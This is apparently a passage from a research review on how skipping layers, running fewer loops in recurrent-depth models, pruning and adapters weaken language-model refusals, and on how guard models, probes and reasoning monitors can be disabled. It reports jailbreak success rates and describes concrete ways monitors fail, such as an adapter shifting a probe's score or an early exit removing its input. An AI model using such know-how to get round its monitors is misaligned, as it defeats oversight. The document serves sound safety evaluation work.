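Excluding the broken models, the choice of requests explains part of the disagreement. FlexiDepth lost most of its safety on jailbreaks but little on StrongREJECT's plain requests. Both studies in which skipping layers damaged maths ability before refusal used plain requests. Their models might have done much worse on jailbreaks, especially since small models often start with weaker refusals.

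Training probably explains more about whether skipping layers harms maths or refusals first. FlexiDepth trains its added parts to preserve ordinary performance, an objective that does not reward refusing. Such training can restore maths performance while leaving refusals damaged. Without it, maths performance drops early, perhaps because one wrong step spoils a long calculation, whereas a refusal needs only a few words.

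Two other results support this explanation. Before its safety training, SafeDepth solved 67.78% of GSM8K problems but gave unsafe answers to 46.80% of WildJailbreak requests, much like FlexiDepth. Dhoka and colleagues retrained their pruned Qwen model on different mixtures of data. Before pruning, the model had refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture that included refusals, it refused 52% to 59% of harmless prompts, roughly the original level of over-refusal. After retraining on a mixture without safety data, it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, even though its refusal gap, the difference between those two rates, was 0.44, almost the same as the original 0.46.

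Which layers are missing also matters. In FlexiDepth, restoring layer 18 or 20 cut unsafe answers by more than half, while restoring layer 32 had no effect. Removing one or two layers from the end of a model, as Azizi and colleagues seem to have done, may therefore be a mild test of refusals. The layer numbers won't carry over exactly to other models, and the Balcony results show that even two generations of Llama can differ a lot.

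The Balcony study contradicts the others less than it seems to, because it measured how often an attack succeeded on models that may never have learned to refuse, and some of its exits had lost much of their ability to answer. Its results don't show that a safety-tuned model becomes safer when it runs fewer layers. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by removing the same layers from one safety-tuned model, with and without retraining, and using both plain and disguised requests.

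### How SafeDepth trains its router

Li and Harris designed SafeDepth to account for safety when choosing which layers to skip. For each token and each of the 32 layers, a small router takes as input the token's current state, the layer's number and whether the model is in prefill or decoding. It computes probabilities for running and skipping the layer, then picks the more likely option. The small modules that replace skipped layers first learn to imitate those layers, and then the router trains in two stages.

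The first stage, which uses general instruction data, trains the router and the replacement modules together to minimise:

loss = error in predicting the target text + λ₁ × difference from the full model's next-token probabilities + λ₂ × average probability of running a layer

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between imitating the full model and saving computation. The loss has no safety term. The router makes yes-or-no choices when it computes the output, but these choices provide no gradient, so training adjusts the probabilities behind them.

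The second stage changes only the router. An unsafe answer doesn't reveal which of the thousands of choices behind it was at fault, so the procedure searches for them:

1. It reverses the router's choices at one layer for all the prompt's tokens, then generates the whole answer again.
2. If the answer becomes safe, it goes back to the original choices and reverses that layer for one token at a time.
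3. It records a reversal as successful only if the new answer is safe, complete and free of repetition. The reversal can run a skipped layer or skip one that ran.
4. If no single reversal works, it tries a limited number of combinations and records a successful combination as a unit.
5. It trains the router to prefer the successful reversals, then repeats the search with the updated router.

For each request, the training loss compares the successful reversals with all those tested:

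loss = −log(sum of e^score over successful reversals / sum of e^score over all tested reversals)

Suppose the search tested three reversals and one succeeded. If the router gives each a score of 0, the loss is −log(1/3) = 1.10. Raising the successful reversal's score to 2 lowers the loss to −log(e²/(e² + 2)) = 0.24. A separate term discourages changes to routes that already gave safe and useful answers, and harmless requests serve as a check against new refusals. After training, the router runs without the search or the judge.

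### How much safety SafeDepth recovers

The table gives unsafe-response rates on five sets of harmful requests and refusal rates on two sets of harmless ones, in per cent.

| Test | Full depth | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 3.77 | 11.95 | 5.72 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33 | 41.67 | 30.21 |
| HarmBench, disguised | 9.00 | 55.44 | 25.25 |
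| JailbreakBench, disguised | 4.50 | 41.00 | 21.00 |
| XSTest, harmless | 4.40 | 12.00 | 4.00 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 21.88 | 5.47 | 8.59 |

SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth on every harmful set, and it refused harmless XSTest prompts about as rarely as the original. On WildJailbreak, unsafe answers fell from 40 to 29 out of 96, a difference small enough to be chance. The unsafe rate roughly halved on disguised HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests. Those results are more convincing because the samples were larger and because the second training stage used data from WildJailbreak but not from the other two sets.

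SafeDepth still gave 3.6 times as many unsafe answers as the full-depth model on WildJailbreak, and more than four times as many on disguised JailbreakBench requests. On plain requests it came within two points of the full-depth model. The comparison with FlexiDepth is also uneven because only SafeDepth received safety data.

Restoring all of FlexiDepth's layers during prefill is a simpler repair than SafeDepth, and it did better on WildJailbreak. It cut the rate of unsafe answers to 9.6%, but the model then refused 27.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. An operator might accept SafeDepth's extra unsafe answers to avoid that over-refusal, but Li and Harris don't compare the two options or test full-depth prefill with SafeDepth's own router.

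Without the second stage, the unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was 46.80% and the refusal rate on XSTest was 15.20%. Adding the stage lowered the GSM8K score by about one point and increased computation by 4.8%. The WildJailbreak comparison again mixes samples, because 46.80% fits 250 prompts and 30.21%, the rate with the second stage, fits 96. The fall in over-refusal was measured on the same 250 prompts with and without the stage. When the researchers instead stopped storing keys and values for skipped layers, unsafe responses rose to 68.80% and refusals of harmless prompts to 66.00%. That model had lost nearly all its maths ability, so both figures probably reflect broken text, as with ShortGPT.

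SafeDepth saves computation on some requests but not on others. It used 29.7% less computation than the full-depth model on GSM8K, partly because its answers were shorter. On WildJailbreak's harmful requests it used about 35% more, because its answers averaged 252 tokens, compared with 123 for the full-depth model. It also scored lower on MMLU, at 58.79%, compared with 66.95% for the full-depth model and 65.52% for FlexiDepth.

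### Protecting refusals when pruning within layers

A related method keeps every layer but drops parts of each one, choosing which parts to drop while the model runs. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing technique called Probe Pruning. Probe Pruning first runs a few of the prompt's tokens through several layers to find which channels (individual inputs to a weight matrix) matter for that prompt, then removes the others.

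Their version also compares the channel activity with stored patterns from harmful and harmless prompts. If the new prompt looks more like the harmful ones, the method first keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total, and then chooses the rest by the usual measure of importance. The inequality printed in the paper is presumably a mistake, because it would trigger this protection for prompts that look harmless. This approach needs the model to represent harmfulness before the refusal has formed. The probe results from FlexiDepth suggest that this is often possible.

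With 30% of channels removed, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of WildJailbreak prompts under the new method, 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% when the channels were chosen at random. Patel and colleagues treat the unpruned model's decisions as correct but don't report its refusal rate, so it isn't clear how much of the original refusal behaviour the new method preserved.

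## What running fewer loops does to refusals in recurrent-depth models

Skipping layers in an ordinary transformer takes weights out of use, and most layer-skipping methods also add trained parts. Recurrent-depth models allow a cleaner test of the argument from unchanged weights, because running two loops instead of four still uses every weight and adds nothing. Azizi and colleagues ran this test in an October 2026 preprint. At half their normal depth, two small models helped with three to five times as many harmful requests, but a larger model hardly changed.

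### How the experiments worked

Azizi and colleagues tested Huginn-0125 and four versions of Ouro. The Ouro models come in two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, and each size has a base version and a "Thinking" version that had extra training in reasoning. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that Ouro receives the prompt once and passes only its internal state to later loops, whereas Huginn receives the prompt again at every loop. An effect that appears in both families is therefore unlikely to come from that design choice.

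The 260 harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench, AdvBench and the unsafe part of XSTest. The 200 harmless ones were JailbreakBench's harmless counterparts and safe XSTest prompts. Many of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, so the over-refusal rates below are probably higher than ordinary users would see. The three Ouro models other than the base Ouro-2.6B also attempted 120 GSM8K problems at each depth.

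Running fewer loops changes how long and how fluent the answers are, which can mislead a judge. Azizi and colleagues therefore filtered out broken text and measured refusals in four ways:

1. The model answers freely, up to 512 tokens.
2. The researchers cap the model's reasoning, force it to start its answer, and judge only the answer.
3. They cut each prompt's answers to the same length at every depth.
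4. The model generates no text. The researchers compare the probability it gives to a sentence that begins to comply with the probability it gives to a refusal.

### Half the loops

The table gives the results for free answers. The two safety measures count only coherent answers. These runs did not include the base version of Ouro-2.6B.

| Model | Loops | Coherent (%) | GSM8K (%) | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance (%) |
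|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 0.737 | 7.9 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 88.1 | 70.0 | 0.565 | 23.6 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 58.5 | 43.3 | 0.264 | 27.0 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 0.827 | 3.8 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 99.2 | 69.2 | 0.644 | 20.5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 37.7 | 30.8 | 0.133 | 62.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 0.834 | 3.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 100.0 | 78.3 | 0.801 | 5.4 |
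| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 96.2 | 51.7 | 0.463 | 34.4 |

When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran two loops instead of four, the number of GSM8K maths problems it solved fell from 93 to 83 out of 120, while the number of harmful requests it gave real help with rose from 10 to 53. Nearly all its answers were coherent, so the filter can't have produced this rise. An operator who checked only the maths score might well accept the two-loop setting.

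Ouro-2.6B-Thinking kept its safety behaviour at two loops. It helped with 14 harmful requests instead of 9, a difference that could be chance, and its refusal gap barely changed. Its harmful compliance rose sharply only at one loop. Its maths score also fell by more than a third at that setting, so an operator who tested quality would probably reject it. Two sizes of Ouro are too few to show that larger models are generally safer at reduced depth, and none of the tested models has more than about 3.5 billion weights.

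The rise in harmful compliance in the 1.4-billion-weight Thinking model is well supported, but its size is less certain. With a larger judge from the same family, harmful compliance was 2.7% with four loops and 16.3% with two. When the researchers sampled answers at random, the rates were 6.8% and 21.0%, a threefold rise, compared with fivefold when the model always took the most probable token.

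The first three ways of measuring refusals also agree closely. With two or more loops, the refusal gaps they give for the same model differ by at most 0.035. The measurement without generated text supports the effect less strongly. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the share of harmful prompts on which the complying sentence was more probable rose from 40.5% at four loops to 77.0% at one, while the share for harmless prompts barely changed. In Ouro-1.4B, the share for harmful prompts fell slightly, from 89.5% to 87.0%. Azizi and colleagues still count this model as evidence for the effect, because the complying sentence's average advantage in log-probability rose on harmful prompts and fell on harmless ones. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect even by that measure.

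### Whether refusals go first

Azizi and colleagues write that running fewer loops reduces these models' safety more than it reduces anything else they measured. In their main example, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 89% of its maths accuracy at two loops, while its harmful compliance rises 5.3-fold. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how much of a success rate remains and the other how much a failure rate grew. The share of harmful requests that the model did not help with fell from 96.2% to 79.5%, which means it kept 83% of that rate, compared with 89% for maths. The 5.3-fold rise is large partly because harmful compliance started near zero, but an operator worried about misuse has good reason to count harmful answers.

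A fairer comparison at one loop subtracts the share of maths accuracy that each model kept from the share of its refusal gap that it kept, so a negative result means that the model lost a larger share of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy. The result was −0.237 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (95% interval −0.430 to −0.046), −0.194 for Ouro-1.4B (−0.406 to 0.017) and −0.090 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (−0.250 to 0.072). The last two intervals include zero, so the experiment shows that refusals fall faster than maths accuracy in only one of the three models.

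Running fewer loops hurts performance on harder tasks more than on GSM8K. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed Ouro, tested it at different depths in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking scored 46.3% with four loops, 25.0% with two and 0.3% with one. At two loops it therefore kept 54% of its score, compared with 78% of its refusal gap in the Azizi experiments. Refusals can weaken while results on easy tests still look acceptable, but an operator who tested competition maths would have noticed the damage.

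### Recognising harm without refusing

The one-loop models still represented whether a request was harmful. Azizi and colleagues trained a probe on the internal state after each loop. They then computed a refusal direction at each loop from prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, and used cosine similarity to compare it with the direction at full depth.

| Model | Probe AUC, 1 loop | Probe AUC, 4 loops | Cosine, 1 loop | Cosine, 2 loops | Refusal gap kept at 1 loop (%) |
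|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.412 | 0.801 | 36 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.486 | 0.910 | 16 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.842 | 0.965 | 56 |

The probe worked almost as well after one loop as after four, but the refusal direction was still changing. The information was therefore present after one loop, but not in the form that produces a refusal. The final step reads the state in the same way at every depth. If it responds to the full-depth direction, then a refusal signal of strength 1 along the one-loop direction in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking reaches it with a strength of only 0.486.

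The researchers tested whether the direction affects behaviour by removing it from the state at full depth. Ouro-1.4B then stopped refusing most harmful requests, but the two Thinking models kept most of their refusals. Adding the direction back at one loop made all three models refuse more, but it clearly restored some separation between harmful and harmless prompts only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The direction therefore contributes to refusals, but it can't be their only cause in the Thinking models.

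The unsettled direction also explains the one-loop results better than the two-loop ones. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the cosine had reached 0.910 after two loops, and the full-depth direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as after four (AUC 0.965 versus 0.971). Yet the model still helped with a fifth of the harmful requests. Azizi and colleagues argue that models whose direction settles early keep more of their refusals. The larger model fits this pattern, but the two smaller ones show the reverse, since Ouro-1.4B had the lower cosine of the two but kept more of its refusal gap.

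Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar difference between the two sizes when they measured how far the state moved at each loop. They counted a token as settled if the last steps were less than a quarter as large as the first ones. In Ouro-2.6B, 93–96% of tokens settled, compared with only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B and 40–62% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

In Ouro, the most probable token no longer changed after the first loop for 76–89% of answer tokens. This can be consistent with a large loss of refusals, because the measurement used answers that the model had already written with all its loops, and a refusal that has begun tends to continue. A model that runs only one loop has to choose the opening words itself, and a change there can alter the whole answer.

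Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, explain the link between loops and safety differently, suggesting that a shallow model has trouble telling harmful questions from harmless ones. They plotted the model's internal states for 100 questions of each kind along the axes on which the states varied most. The two groups moved apart as the number of loops rose, and most unsafe answers were to questions near the boundary between them. The probe results count against a strong version of this explanation, because a plot of the largest variations can miss a signal that a trained probe finds. Both explanations could be partly right, since AUC improved slightly with more loops.

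### Other measurements and jailbreaks

Zhu and colleagues measured safety at different loop counts the year before Azizi and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had done so. Zhu and colleagues ran both sizes of Ouro with one to eight loops on 330 harmful requests and found that the answers became less harmful as the loops increased, even beyond the four used in training. But accuracy fell beyond four loops. On a set of olympiad problems, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking dropped from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight. A harmfulness score alone can't show whether such a model has become safer or merely refuses and fails more often.

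Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, the closest study to an independent replication. They tested the base versions of Ouro on four sets of harmful requests, first as plain requests and then with three automated jailbreak methods. The table gives the percentage of answers that the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful.

| Model | Requests | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
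|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Plain | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Jailbreaks | 29.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Plain | 41.1 | 21.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Jailbreaks | 48.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 71.5 |

On plain requests, halving the depth of Ouro-1.4B again made it less safe, but by a smaller factor. Ouro-2.6B was somewhat safer with two loops than with four, about as safe with three, and much less safe with one. Under the automated attacks, both models were safest with one loop.

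That last result resembles the one for the Balcony exits, where the attack also worked less well at shallow depth, and it may have the same cause. A one-loop model may be unable to follow an elaborate prompt or to write an answer that counts as harmful. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, and Wang and colleagues did not filter out broken text.

The Azizi experiments, which used fixed jailbreak templates, found the opposite effect. Running Ouro-2.6B-Thinking for one loop instead of at full depth raised harmful compliance from 8.0% to 44.7% without a template, and from 71.7% to 83.0% with a role-play template. The studies used different attacks and different versions of Ouro, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they show that neither a low nor a high loop count is always safer.

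An attacker doesn't need to know how many loops a service runs. Wang and colleagues ran one of their safety-trained models with three loops. Attacks built against two loops succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 63.2% for attacks built against three.

### Letting the model choose its own depth

Ouro's exit gate produces a probability of stopping after each loop, and the model stops at the first loop t for which:

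p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t > q

If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold q of 0.5 stops the model after two loops and a threshold of 0.8 stops it after three. Zhu and colleagues say the threshold adjusts computation and "safety strictness" together. But they train the gate to stop when further loops no longer improve next-token prediction, and that objective does not distinguish harmful requests from others.

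The learned gate that decides when to stop looping runs almost the same number of loops for harmful and harmless prompts. At the lowest threshold that Azizi and colleagues tried, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops for harmful prompts and 2.40 for harmless ones. Across all models and thresholds, the difference was never more than 0.058 of a loop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that simple measures of confidence sometimes match or beat learned gates even on accuracy.

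Azizi and colleagues conclude that the gate does not repair the loss of refusals, which holds for the two Thinking models but not for Ouro-1.4B. The Thinking models' refusal gaps under the gate were about the same as with a fixed number of loops using equal compute. With the gate at its lowest threshold, Ouro-1.4B averaged 1.85 loops and had a refusal gap of 0.703, compared with 0.712 at full depth and about 0.47 at a fixed depth using the same compute. The gate apparently gave more loops to the prompts that needed them, harmful or not.

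The researchers also simulated choosing a depth for each request. Choosing with advance knowledge of how the model would answer each prompt at each depth gave a gap of 0.896 on Ouro-1.4B with only 1.52 loops on average, but no real system has that knowledge. Choosing based only on whether each prompt was harmful did little better than a fixed depth, and sometimes worse.

The over-refusal rates explain why. Suppose an operator runs harmful prompts at four loops and harmless ones at one. Ouro-1.4B refuses 88.7% of harmful prompts at four loops but also 40.0% of harmless prompts at one loop, so:

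refusal gap = 0.887 − 0.400 = 0.487

That is worse than running two loops for every prompt (0.565), even though it takes 2.7 loops on average. Harmless prompts also need the extra loops, so that the model doesn't refuse them by mistake. An operator who could identify harmful prompts this reliably would do better to block them.

Processing the prompt at full depth removed most of FlexiDepth's unsafe answers, but it would probably do less for Ouro. Each Ouro loop stores its own keys and values, so an answer token that runs two loops reads only what the prompt's first two loops stored, which later loops don't change. Only the first answer token would come from the full-depth state. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can instead reuse the last loop's keys and values while it generates, with almost no loss on GSM8K. This might let answer tokens that run fewer loops read a full-depth prompt, but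 nobody seems to have tested how it affects refusals.

Self-speculative decoding is a safer way to save time than running fewer loops. Zhu and colleagues propose drafting tokens with an early loop and checking them with the last one. If the check is exact, the model refuses as it would at full depth, but the operator saves less because every token still goes through all the loops.

### Training at the last loop or at random loops

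Safety training normally rewards the right answer after the last loop only. Azizi and colleagues compared this with training that picks a loop at random for each example:

last-loop training: loss = L₄

random-loop training: loss = L_k, where k is 1, 2, 3 or 4

L_k is the error in the model's answer after loop k. Each method was used to train a rank-16 adapter for Ouro-1.4B on the same data: 1,200 harmful requests with refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 maths problems. The maths problems included worked solutions because without them the model learned to answer everything in one line. All columns except the refusal gap are percentages.

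| Adapter | Loops | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 88.7 | 15.0 | 0.737 | 7.9 | 78.3 |
| None | 2 | 71.6 | 15.1 | 0.565 | 23.6 | 70.0 |
| None | 1 | 66.4 | 40.0 | 0.264 | 27.0 | 43.3 |
| Last-loop | 4 | 97.7 | 23.6 | 0.741 | 0.4 | 80.0 |
| Last-loop | 2 | 98.8 | 44.9 | 0.539 | 1.2 | 61.7 |
| Last-loop | 1 | 98.3 | 86.5 | 0.118 | 0.9 | 31.7 |
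| Random-loop | 4 | 97.3 | 17.6 | 0.797 | 1.5 | 78.3 |
| Random-loop | 2 | 97.7 | 27.5 | 0.701 | 1.2 | 66.7 |
| Random-loop | 1 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 0.399 | 0.8 | 30.0 |

Both adapters held compliance with harmful requests to 1.5% or less at these depths. At one loop, however, the model refused 86.5% of harmless requests with the last-loop adapter and 58.5% with the random-loop adapter. It refused 92.6% with a third adapter, which weighted the loops by the gate's stopping probabilities.

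These results also show that a safety adapter can behave differently at another depth. Attaching the last-loop adapter at the full depth of four loops raised over-refusal by 8.6 points, and halving the loops without an adapter raised it by 0.1. If the two effects added up, the model would refuse 23.7% of harmless prompts with both changes, but it refused 44.9%. Testing each change separately would have missed most of this increase.

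The advantage of random-loop training held up across three random training seeds for both adapters. At one loop, the refusal gap ranged from 0.371 to 0.520 with random-loop training and from 0.024 to 0.118 with last-loop training. But the adapter doesn't make one loop practical, because a model that refuses more than half of harmless prompts is still hard to use, even if many of those prompts sound dangerous. Two loops look more promising, since harmful compliance falls from 23.6% to 1.2% while over-refusal rises from 15.1% to 27.5%.

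Random-loop training may slightly reduce accuracy at full depth. Over three seeds, the adapters averaged 75.0% on GSM8K, compared with 78.3% for the original model, a difference of four problems out of 120. Azizi and colleagues say that the training does not reduce accuracy, because the first adapter matched the original model. Random-loop training was also no better than last-loop training against jailbreak templates. Under the role-play template at full depth, harmful compliance was 23.3% with the random-loop adapter and 11.3% with the last-loop one.

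The benefit took a different form on Huginn, where random-loop training seems to have made the model safer mainly by making it refuse more of everything. The released model hardly distinguished harmful from harmless requests, so the researchers had to teach it to refuse. After last-loop training, harmful compliance was 3.1% at 32 loops but 19.4% at four. Random-loop training kept it at or below 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32. The refusal gap was slightly smaller with random-loop training than with last-loop training at every setting from four loops up, for example 0.379 compared with 0.453 at four loops, though each of these differences could be due to chance.

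Wang and colleagues also found severe over-refusal after training at the last loop only, though they trained the whole model rather than an adapter. Their fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B refused 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts with four loops, 62.8% with two and 1.2% with one, so over-refusal doesn't always get worse as the number of loops decreases. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 10.0% with four loops and 7.6% with two.

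Wang and colleagues were less successful with training at several depths. Their LoopDPO method trains on pairs of better and worse answers and averages the loss over all four loops, as random-loop training does on average over many examples. Their automated attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Ouro-1.4B trained this way and 21.1% of the time against the same model trained only at the last loop. This doesn't refute the Azizi result, because the advantage it showed on Ouro was in over-refusal, which Wang and colleagues report for their other methods but not for LoopDPO. Both of their models also started from a version fine-tuned at the last loop.

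The harmfulness rates after training also need to be read with some caution. Fine-tuning trained the model to summarise its intended answer and then check whether it was safe. In one example, the model outlined a plan for stealing health records, judged the plan unsafe and refused, but the classifier still counted the attack as a success. Part of the difference in rates between depths may therefore reflect how often the model writes such a summary.

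Their own remedy, SafeBridge, gives each loop from 2 to 4 its own trained numbers, which rescale and shift each layer's output. It also passes the state after loop 2 directly to one or more later loops, and trains with labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. SafeBridge cut the attacks' success rate to 4.6% on Ouro-1.4B and 9.9% on Ouro-2.6B. It adds about 0.02% more weights but retrains all the existing ones, so refusal tests on the original model no longer apply. With two loops, Ouro-1.4B still refused 51.6% of the safe XSTest prompts.

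## What happens to guard models, internal monitors and removed knowledge

Refusals are rarely a model's only safeguard. An operator may also use a guard model to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe, a probe to detect harmfulness from the model's internal state, or a second model to check its written reasoning. The developer may have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. These safeguards depend on different things, so a change that disables one may leave another intact.

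| Safeguard | What it depends on | What can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model | Its own weights, and text similar to its training data | Unfamiliar text, or retraining the guard |
| Guard adapter on the same backbone | Being loaded, and the backbone's features | An adapter swap, a merged task adapter, skipped layers |
| Probe | The state at one or more layers | An adapter that shifts the state, an exit below the layer |
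| Check of written reasoning | Reasoning that states what decided the answer | A different number of loops, an adapter that shortens answers |
| Unlearning | Weight changes that suppress knowledge | Further fine-tuning, compression, skipped layers |

### Separate guard models

A separate guard model takes only text as input, so changing the served model's adapters or depth can't damage it directly. But the text it receives may change. An adapter for legal work, for example, brings legal requests and answers, which may contain terms that were rare in the guard's training data.

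Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, tested guards on 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. One harmful request asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. It sounds innocent to anyone who doesn't know that a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. The table compares average F1 scores on public safety benchmarks with those on this specialist text. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

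| Guard | Prompts, public | Prompts, specialist | Answers, public | Answers, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 | 58.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |

ShieldGemma missed most of the specialist harm, but WildGuard did about as well on specialist text as on the public sets, and Llama Guard 3 did better on specialist answers than on public ones. So specialist language doesn't make guards fail in general. However, WildGuard's average hides a score of only 62.8 on medical answers. ExpGuard's lead on specialist prompts comes largely from training on data made the same way as the test. Without that data, its score on those prompts fell to 85.3, close to WildGuard's. Its score on specialist answers fell only to 92.0, so its lead there must have another cause.

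GPT-4o wrote the harmful specialist prompts, and experts checked only the finance labels. The answers came from ordinary models, so the test covers unfamiliar subjects but not the changes in style or the broken text that adapters and missing layers can cause. In the nearest measured failure of that kind, WildGuard gave implausible labels to the garbled answers of a pruned Llama model.

An operator may also fine-tune the guard itself for a new field, which changes the weights that made it reliable. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained rank-8 adapters for three guards on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. On 20 harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% for Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for LlamaGuard-3.

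This is weak evidence that the guards stopped working. A guard outputs a label, and a keyword search for refusals doesn't measure how many labels are correct. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance. The Granite Guardian result may also come from a technical fault. After fine-tuning, the distance between its average states for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly 0.00, and so was their similarity to the original states. A fault that turned every recorded state into zeros would produce the same figures. Fine-tuning a guard on unrelated data is still risky, but these experiments don't show how much accuracy the guard loses.

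### Guards built as adapters

A separate guard model needs its own memory and computation, which are scarce on a phone. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, instead trained low-rank adapters that reuse the chat model's own features to moderate content. They report adding 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing approaches. Their design has two paths, so the guard adapter doesn't affect the chat model's answers.

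Such a guard works only if the server runs the guard path. A vLLM server allows one adapter per prompt, so a request that uses a task adapter can't use a guard adapter in the same pass. The operator has to send the text through again with the guard adapter selected. The second pass takes extra time, but it runs without the task adapter, so the guard works on the backbone it was trained for.

Merging the task adapter into the weights removes that advantage. The guard adapter was trained to correct the output of the backbone alone, but after the merge both passes include the task adapter's correction.

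Skipping layers can also remove part of a guard. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) attaches a small side network to the backbone and, for Gemma2-9B, uses layers 11, 21, 32 and 42. If the model exited after layer 24, the side network would have only layers 11 and 21.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, which uses one adapter to label text and another to reconstruct readable reasoning for the label on demand. The two adapters are trained together, so an operator who updates only the first might get correct labels with misleading explanations. All these failures are inferred from how the guards are built, and how often they occur in practice is unknown.

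### Probes on the internal state

A probe of a guard model's internal states can catch harm that the model's own verdict misses. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied records of AI agents using software tools. Some pairs of records differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The verdicts of three guard models ranked the unsafe record as the riskier one no more often than chance, but a direction in the models' internal states did so in up to 94% of pairs.

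Jiao and Anderson then built a monitor called TACIT. In its simplest form, it passes a record through an unmodified language model and applies a probe to the state at one layer:

probability of harm = σ(u·x + c)

Here x is the state after rescaling, u is a list of trained weights, c is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. On Qwen3-4B, the probe worked best at layer 22 of 36. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe records, was 80.9 at that layer and 79.0 at the last.

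If the model exits after layer 21, this probe receives no input. Exiting after layer 22 does not affect the probe and saves about 39% of the layer computation. A version of the probe that combines several layers scored 86.2 at full depth and 85.3 with layers up to 22. If the model instead skipped layer 22, the probe would receive the state from layer 21, which it could still process but was not trained on.

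TACIT avoids these problems because it probes its own frozen copy of the backbone rather than the monitored agent. As with a separate guard model, an adapter on the agent can affect TACIT only through the text. Running the copy requires an extra pass of about 40 milliseconds. Probing the served model directly would avoid that pass, but the probe would then depend on the served model's adapters and depth.

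To see how an adapter can mislead such a probe, suppose it flags a request when u·x + c is above 0, and the adapter changes the state from x to x + d:

new score = u·x + c + u·d

Suppose a harmful request scored 0.8 and a harmless one −0.6, and the change in score, u·d, is −1 for both. The new scores are −0.2 and −1.6, so the probe misses the harmful request, although the two scores are as far apart as before. Lowering the threshold to −0.9 would fix this. If d differs between prompts, the harmless request may score higher than the harmful one, and the operator would then have to retrain the probe. The shift in the state need not be large overall, because a probe can rely heavily on a few of the state's numbers. In TACIT's probe, 23 of the 2,560 numbers carry half of the signal for unsafe tool use, and 16 carry half of the signal for harmful content.

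A probe trained before a model is adapted can become less accurate afterwards, though this has been tested directly on few models. Li, Si and colleagues found that the accuracy of old probes dropped by more than 10% at every layer of an adapted Llama-2-chat-7B. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that even safety training can make an old probe less accurate.

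The information that the probe used may still be in the model. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data still recognise harmful prompts but comply more readily. When Jiao and Anderson fully fine-tuned their two backbones and trained new readouts on them, the scores were 86.5 and 87.0, slightly higher than on the frozen backbones. Retraining a probe after each change to the model may therefore work well, but a good score for a retrained probe doesn't show whether the old one still works. Similarly, Azizi and colleagues trained a probe for each loop of recurrent models, so their strong results at reduced depth don't show whether a probe trained at one depth would work at another.

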